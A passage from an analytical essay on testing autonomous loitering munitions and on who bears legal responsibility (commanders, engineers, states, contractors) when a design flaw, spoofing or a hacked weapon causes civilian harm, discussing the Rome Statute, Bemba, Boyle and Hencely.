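Testers could check whether the logs reveal an incident's cause by staging 30 incidents, ten with a design fault, ten with a crew error and ten with an intrusion, and giving only the records to investigators who weren't there. Guessing would identify the right cause in about ten cases, so if the investigators get only 12 right, the log needs more information. Someone must also read the logs of ordinary flights. The crews in GAO's 2018 study had records of the attacks on their systems but didn't read them.

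### Whether there is time in a war

The strongest objection to such a programme is the pace of the war in Ukraine, where a tested design may be out of date within months. The forged command that brought down Russian drones worked only for a time, and Ukraine's National Guard has largely switched from radio to fibre-optic drones. An army that spends a year testing a radio may field it after the enemy has learned to jam it, and soldiers will die while they wait for a replacement.

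Pilots still choose the targets for most drones now in production, and a pilot who notices a drone drifting off course can often abandon the attack. If a munition selects its own targets, its designers have to find that fault before launch. The piloted drones are therefore poor evidence that autonomous weapons don't need testing.

Combat experience replaces only part of the testing. Crews quickly report drones that fall, lose their signal or miss a tank, but they may never learn that a munition beyond radio range hit a bus. Feedback from the front will therefore improve the hit rate faster than it reduces wrong strikes, unless somebody investigates both kinds of failure.

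Mass production also makes testing cheaper per weapon. An army that buys 100,000 munitions could run 3,000 trial flights and lose less than 3% of the order, because most of the munitions could fly again. The same number of trials would be impractical for an army that buys only 300. Larger orders also make testing more necessary, since a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about 100 failures among 100,000 munitions, and one exploitable flaw could affect the entire stock.

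Weapons arrive late mainly for reasons other than security tests. GAO found that major American programmes take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability, and traced many delays to immature technology and rigid requirements. Some testing could also go faster. CNAS (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends adapting test safety rules to uncrewed systems, where a crash puts fewer lives at risk. The Department of War's manual includes a separate process for urgent purchases, so American policy does not exempt them from security tests.

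A wartime army could approve the munition in steps. Within a week, testers could replay every known attack in the laboratory, check that the abort order and the boundary work, and fly a few trials. Passing these tests would justify using the munition over open country with a working link, but not over towns or without an operator. The approval could expire after 90 days. To renew or widen it, the sponsor would have to supply results from further trials, logs of combat flights and the attack team's findings. If the army lets the approval continue automatically, munitions left over from the war will enter its permanent stock with only a week of testing.

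## Who answers when a design decision or a hacked weapon causes unlawful harm

If the loitering munition kills twelve people on a bus, the courts may punish nobody, even if investigators can tell from its logs exactly why it happened. This is because much of what goes wrong at the design stage is carelessness, which is seldom a war crime. A state can still owe reparation when none of its officials committed a crime, and a manufacturer can owe damages under civil law. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) examines how far criminal law and state responsibility apply to the people who design and use such weapons.

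### When a superior answers for subordinates

Principle (d) relies on a chain of command, as does the doctrine of command responsibility in international criminal law. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, makes military commanders criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their "effective command and control" if the crimes resulted from a failure to control those forces properly. The commander must have known, or should have known in the circumstances, that the forces were committing crimes or about to do so, and must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes or to refer them for prosecution.

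If the munition's crew planned to use it against a column of refugees, and the brigade commander heard of the plan and did nothing, Article 28 would apply whether or not the munition was autonomous.

The bus is a harder case. The operator believed it was a radar vehicle, and the captain had followed the instructions. Neither intended to attack civilians, so neither committed a crime. Article 28 makes superiors responsible for crimes by their forces, so without a crime the brigade commander is not guilty under it, however carelessly he or she supervised the crew.

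A programme manager fits the doctrine even less well. Effective control means the practical ability to prevent or punish crimes. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) lists signs of it from the trial of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader who was later acquitted on appeal. These signs include the power to order forces into combat, withdraw them and discipline them. A programme manager can delay a delivery but cannot order the captain's crew to stop firing. An engineer may have more influence than anyone over what the munition hits, but international courts have held that influence alone is not effective control.

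The knowledge test is also more lenient for civilian superiors, who can be liable only if they knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. A head of engineering who never asked about the false alarm rate would not be liable under that test, even if someone on the staff had committed a crime.

### Whether the munition can be a subordinate

The lawyers Buchan and Tsagourias propose treating the weapon as the subordinate. They write about cyber weapons that select and attack computer networks, but their reasoning would apply to the munition too. A soldier who makes independent decisions is still a subordinate, because a commander can give orders, watch what happens, correct mistakes and withdraw the soldier. A commander can do much the same with an autonomous weapon, using technical means instead of discipline. Buchan and Tsagourias also think commanders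 answer for neglecting their own duty, not for taking part in someone else's crime.

On this view, the brigade commander might be responsible for what happened to the bus even though the captain and the operator were innocent. Before using the weapon, commanders would have to make sure that engineers had tested it, protected it from interference and limited where and for how long it could operate, though they would not have to check every line of code.

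The proposal has the merit of placing blame on someone who could have acted, but it is hard to reconcile with current law. A crime requires a guilty state of mind, and a munition has none. Some scholars cited by Bo and colleagues therefore accept only a chargeable offence by a human subordinate as the basis for a commander's responsibility. Under Article 22 of the Rome Statute, judges also may not extend the definition of a crime by analogy, and comparing a munition to a soldier is an analogy. Buchan and Tsagourias could reply that Article 28 defines a form of responsibility, not a crime. But under another of the 2019 principles, states should not anthropomorphise these technologies, and a military court would do so if it treated a munition as a disobedient soldier.

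Even if judges accepted the proposal, it would rarely apply to decisions made at the design stage. Buchan and Tsagourias exclude manufacturers, developers and the officials who authorise a weapon for military use. They make an exception for a programmer who makes the final programming decisions while the commander relies on them without question, but they expect this only in "very exceptional circumstances". A contractor's engineer who loads new target profiles at brigade headquarters every morning might qualify for the exception.

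Jamming also makes responsibility harder to assign, since a commander who has lost contact with a weapon may have lost effective control of it too. Buchan and Tsagourias would decide case by case whether control was lost. They add that a reasonable commander would not use a weapon where he or she cannot control it or cannot reliably predict its behaviour. If a commander did so, the fault would lie in the decision to launch, which is a more natural place to look for it than the munition's later behaviour.

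### What the person must have known

The captain can also commit a war crime directly, even if nobody else is guilty. Additional Protocol I covers attacks made "wilfully" that kill or injure civilians, while the Rome Statute covers intentionally directing an attack at civilians, whether or not anyone is hurt. The difference between "wilfully" and "intentionally" matters most when a person knows of a risk and accepts it.

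| State of mind | Example | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The captain sends the munition to kill bus passengers | War crime | War crime |
| Near certainty | The captain knows that only buses in the area match the profile | War crime | War crime |
| Recklessness | The captain knows that about half of all strikes go wrong, and launches near a town | War crime, according to the ICRC | Disputed; many scholars say it is not |
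| Negligence | The captain does not read the page giving the error rates | Not a war crime | Not a war crime for the captain as the attacker |
| Unforeseeable accident | An unknown fault sends the munition into a town | Not a war crime | Not a war crime |

National law can go further. Bo and colleagues note that some states punish certain war crimes committed through negligence, while others treat a failure to take precautions as a disciplinary or administrative matter. Negligence may be hard to prove if a confusing display kept the captain from noticing the danger.

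It is also unclear whether failing to stop an attack is a war crime. Suppose the operator sees the bus with six seconds left and could save the passengers by pressing the abort button, but does not. Additional Protocol I requires states to punish grave breaches that result from a failure to act when someone had a duty to act. But the Rome Statute has no general rule about omissions, because its drafters could not agree on one.

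### The engineer as an accomplice

An engineer who trains the targeting model does not launch anything, so a prosecutor would probably have to show that the engineer helped someone else commit a crime. The International Criminal Court can convict a person for providing the means for a crime only if that person acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it. An engineer who lowers the threshold to meet a contract does so to help the munition find radar vehicles, not to make it hit buses, even if the engineer knows that it sometimes will.

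Some other tribunals have accepted knowledge instead of purpose. The engineer would still have to know that the work would assist a crime, and the work would have to make a substantial difference to it. Either may be hard to prove when a dozen teams are writing software and labelling images.

Time is another obstacle, because a war crime must be connected with an armed conflict. If the engineer finishes the model in 2027 and the war begins in 2033, a court may find that the work was not part of any conflict. Bo and colleagues suggest that the gap would narrow if developers upgraded the software during the war. Such upgrades are likely for the munition, because the army will want to retrain it whenever the enemy changes its camouflage. The engineer who approves a wartime update may therefore face a risk of prosecution that the original designer did not.

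Deliberate sabotage is much easier to prosecute. If an engineer secretly makes the target profile match ambulances, the captain who launches the munition is innocent. Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers someone who commits a crime through another person, whether or not that person is criminally responsible. The saboteur could therefore be guilty as a perpetrator, if the prosecutor can prove the link with an armed conflict.

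### What the state owes

State responsibility avoids most of these difficulties. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the main rules in 2001. A state answers for its armed forces and other organs, including officials who exceed their instructions. A government whose army launched the munition cannot escape responsibility by showing that no single officer was to blame.

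A private contractor's conduct counts as the state's if the contractor acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopted the conduct. This rule may matter less when the state already answers for the attack. The state answers separately for its own failures, such as buying the munition without the legal review that Additional Protocol I requires of its parties.

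A state that exports the munition also has duties. According to Bo and colleagues, a supplier that knows the buyer will use an autonomous weapon unlawfully could be responsible for failing to prevent that use, whatever its intentions. An exporter that keeps supplying software updates after the buyer has repeatedly attacked towns would find it hard to claim it did not know about the unlawful use.

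State responsibility still requires a breach of the law, and a civilian death does not always prove one. Lawyers disagree about whether a mistaken attack breaks the rules if the attacker took proper care. A common test asks what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available. For an autonomous weapon, much of that information comes from the design stage, so a ministry that never measured the weapon's false alarm rate should not be able to rely on its commander's ignorance.

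Enforcement is the weaker part. If the passengers were foreigners, their government could demand reparation, but might choose not to for the sake of an alliance. If they were citizens of the state that launched the munition, no other state may have suffered an injury it could complain about. States also rarely pursue one another over a missing legal review or poor training unless an unlawful attack has followed.

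### Suing the manufacturer

Survivors may have more success against the company that made the munition, though in the United States it could invoke the government contractor defence. This comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Supreme Court case about a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash. His father blamed an escape hatch that opened outwards. The court held that a manufacturer is not liable for a design defect if three conditions hold:

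- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment conformed to them
- the manufacturer warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

In April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) limited this protection for contractors. In 2016, an Afghan employee at Bagram Airfield had built a bomb there and wounded an American soldier, Winston Hencely. An Army investigation blamed Fluor, a contractor on the base, for failing to supervise him, according to Associated Press' *Supreme Court revives wounded veteran's lawsuit against a contractor over suicide bombing* (2026). A lower court had dismissed Hencely's claim because Fluor was involved in combat activities under military command.

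The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. Federal law blocks such a claim only where the conduct can fairly count as the military's own. *Boyle* does not protect a contractor that violated federal policy (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The ruling allowed Hencely's case to continue but did not find Fluor liable. Fluor may still argue that the government approved some of the conduct, since the Army knew of the employee's past Taliban links when it allowed him to work there, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Refuses to Extend ‘Battlefield Preemption’ Defense to Conduct the Government*.

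*Hencely* concerned supervision at a base, but its reasoning is also relevant to weapons. If the contractor honestly reported a 2% false alarm rate and the senior officer then chose the loose setting, the company has a strong defence because it carried out a government decision. But it has little protection if it measured 2% and reported 0.1%. A vague contract also weakens the company's defence. If the ministry asks only for a "cyber resilient" munition and the company chooses a short authentication tag, the company will struggle to show that the government approved precise specifications. Contractors therefore have their own reason to want detailed security requirements.

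The three dissenting judges warned that such lawsuits could require classified material and the questioning of commanders about wartime decisions, according to the law firm Freshfields. These problems would be worse in a case about targeting software. The bus passengers' lawyers would need the threshold, the training data and perhaps the attack team's report, all of which could help an enemy. A judge might restrict access to them so strictly that the passengers could not prove their case.

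The defence can also leave victims with nobody to sue. Clearer evidence that the government chose the threshold gives the contractor better protection, but American law bars claims against the government over combat activities in wartime. American troops injured by a munition that turned back on them could not sue their government either, because the Supreme Court's *Hencely* ruling left in place an older bar on such suits, according to Task & Purpose's *Military contractors no longer have ‘immunity’ to lawsuits brought by troops*. A good design record can therefore establish who made the decision without getting the injured any money, unless the government chooses to pay.

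### A threshold set too low

In the first case, the requirement specified 90% detection but set no limit on false alarms, so the engineers delivered the loose setting. The captain launched near a town without knowing the error rates, and the munition hit the bus.

Nobody has committed a war crime on these facts. The staff officer did not think about false alarms, the engineer followed the contract, and the captain honestly believed that the munition was accurate. Bo and colleagues accept that people who use a weapon may assume that those involved before them acted in good faith. The state probably still broke its duty to take precautions, because it sent the weapon near a town when it could easily have found out that about half of the strikes would hit the wrong object.

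Suppose the senior officer had signed a record giving those figures and approved the munition for use near towns anyway. The signature would prove that the officer knew of the risk. Prosecutors in a country that punishes recklessness could build a case on it, although they would still have to connect the approval with the captain's attack. If the officer had approved the loose setting only for empty desert and the captain had ignored that limit, the captain would be the main suspect. Using a weapon outside the conditions in its legal review or manual can be evidence of intent or knowledge.

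A prosecutor at the International Criminal Court might argue that the officer had the required intent, because it covers anyone who is aware that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events". If the army makes ten independent strikes on the loose setting, the chance that all of them hit radar vehicles is less than one in 1,000. On this argument, the officer was practically certain that some strikes would go wrong.

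This argument is too broad. On the strict setting, about one strike in 17 goes wrong, so an army that makes 50 strikes has about a 95% chance of at least one error. If being certain that some strike in a campaign would go wrong were enough for guilt, officers would become criminals by approving any weapon that their army used often. Some wrong strikes would hit burnt-out lorries and harm nobody. A court would more likely ask what the accused knew about the particular attack, and an officer at the design stage could not know its details.

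The record gives officials a reason not to ask for the error rates, because an official who asks for them and signs for them is easier to prosecute than one who never asks. National military law can correct this by punishing officials who neglect a duty to obtain the figures, even if the neglect is not a war crime.

### A spoofing weakness left unrepaired

In the second case, an attack team reports that slowly drifting satellite signals can move the munition two kilometres off course without triggering an alarm. The contractor supplies corrected software in March, but the programme manager saves money by postponing the update until the depot's next scheduled maintenance. In September the enemy transmits such signals, and the munition strikes a market outside its permitted valley.

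The enemy's interference does not excuse the army, which had known for six months what the signals could do. The state is therefore in a worse position than in the first case. It could have installed the update, stopped using the munition near towns or left a much wider margin around them, but it did none of these.

Whether any person answers depends on who received the warning.

| What the file shows | Who is most exposed |
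|---|---|
| The brigade commander read the report and continued launches near the town | The commander, for knowingly taking the risk |
| The programme manager kept the report from the brigade | The programme manager, mainly under national law |
| The contractor knew of the weakness and told nobody | The contractor, in a civil claim |
| Nobody tested the munition against slowly drifting signals | The state, for failing to take proper care |

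The brigade commander could not have repaired the software but could have refused to launch. In Bemba's case, the appeals judges considered whether the shortcomings in a commander's measures were serious, and whether he knew of them, could practically have corrected them, and had the authority to do so. A brigade commander who had read the report would have had the knowledge and authority to keep the munition away from the market.

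Buchan and Tsagourias consider a similar case, in which an available upgrade would help a weapon distinguish military from civilian networks. A commander who fails to install it should have known that the old version was more likely to attack civilians. Commanders should also act on defects revealed by exercises, technical reports or the press. If engineers cannot correct a defect immediately, the commander should withdraw the weapon until they can. These standards of care are sensible even if one rejects the idea that a weapon can be a subordinate.

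How long the brigade had to install the update also matters. Few people would call the delay careless if the update had arrived the evening before the attack and the brigade was testing it while keeping the munition away from towns. Waiting six months to fit a maintenance schedule is much harder to defend.

A new brigade commander who took over in August would not answer for an attack in July, because the International Criminal Court and earlier tribunals have held that a commander must have had control over the forces when they committed the crimes. But a successor who reads the report and continues the launches personally takes the same risk.

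The people who sent the false signals may also be responsible. If they deliberately steered the munition into the market, they attacked civilians with someone else's weapon. If they only wanted to protect their radars, a court would have to examine what they knew about where the munition might go.

### A takeover that no reasonable design would have stopped

In the third case, the munition requires two keys for any change of target, independent testers have spent eight weeks trying to forge an order, and the army has installed every fix. The enemy then finds a new way to forge signatures and uses it to send the munition into a hospital.

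The hackers chose the hospital as the target and are guilty of a war crime if they knew what it was. Their state is responsible for their actions if they belong to its armed forces or acted on its instructions. The captain and the officials who approved the design committed no crime, because they could not have foreseen the takeover. The captain also lacked effective control once the hackers had taken over. The judges at Bemba's trial treated another authority's exclusive control over the forces as a sign that the accused lacked effective control, and an intruder locking out the crew is closely comparable.

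The state that launched the munition is not automatically responsible for what the enemy did with it. It had to take every feasible precaution, and on these facts it probably did. But that duty continues while the munition is in the air. If the crew notices the takeover, it must try to end the flight by any means it has left. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest warning the other side when nobody can stop a cyber weapon in time, and the army should likewise try to warn the hospital.

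The army can plead surprise only once. The other 299 munitions in the batch accept the same forged signatures, so if the army launches another the next day without fixing the flaw, it is in much the same position as the army that left the spoofing weakness unrepaired. The relevant date is the date of the launch, not of the design approval.

An army that has made a mistake will be tempted to blame hackers. Logs are essential because investigators can use them to distinguish an intruder's order from an error by the targeting software. If the records are missing, reasonable doubt protects the captain in a criminal trial, and the victims have only the army's word for what happened. States have a legal duty to investigate serious allegations, and Bo and colleagues note that failing to do so is itself a breach.

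### Whether there is a gap in accountability

Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), which the campaign delivered to the expert group in March, says that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. The worry is that people will escape punishment because they could not foresee or stop what the weapon did, or because nobody can prove that they could.

The bus case shows why this worry is plausible. The sponsor knew that the munition had to find 90% of radar vehicles, the engineer knew the false alarm rate, and the captain knew that there was a town nearby. One person who knew all three facts and launched anyway would have been reckless, but none of these people was reckless, because each knew only one. A person who aims a rifle usually knows most of what matters, whereas with autonomous weapons that knowledge is routinely divided among several people.

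Those who deny that there is a responsibility gap can answer that a person still decides to launch the weapon. A captain who does not know what it will do has a good reason not to launch it, and launching it anyway may itself be a fault. Criminal law has never held someone responsible for each death in war. If a bomb's fin breaks and the bomb hits a house, there may be no criminal, but the state may still have to answer for the harm. An autonomous weapon may even leave better evidence than a frightened soldier's memory, if its designers have built in proper logs.

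The comparison with the broken fin is the weak part of this reply. Nobody approves a broken fin, but an officer does approve a weapon knowing that one strike in 17, or one in two, will hit the wrong object. The officer is deciding how many mistakes to accept, and current criminal law barely applies to the person who makes that decision. The gap therefore exists for careless decisions at the design stage, but not for people who deliberately use or sabotage a weapon to kill civilians. The rules for states are mostly adequate, but it is hard to hold a government accountable under them.

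Wider criminal liability could discourage thorough testing. Every weakness that an attack team writes down could become evidence against an official, who might then prefer a weaker team or a shorter test. It would be safer to penalize people who hide or ignore a warning than everyone whose design later fails.

Some of the experts and state representatives whom Bo and colleagues consulted thought that a state has a wider responsibility to set up a proper chain of command and control for developing and using these weapons, with new roles if necessary. If the threshold was left at an engineer's default because no official had the job of choosing it, the state could not fairly defend itself by saying that no individual was guilty.
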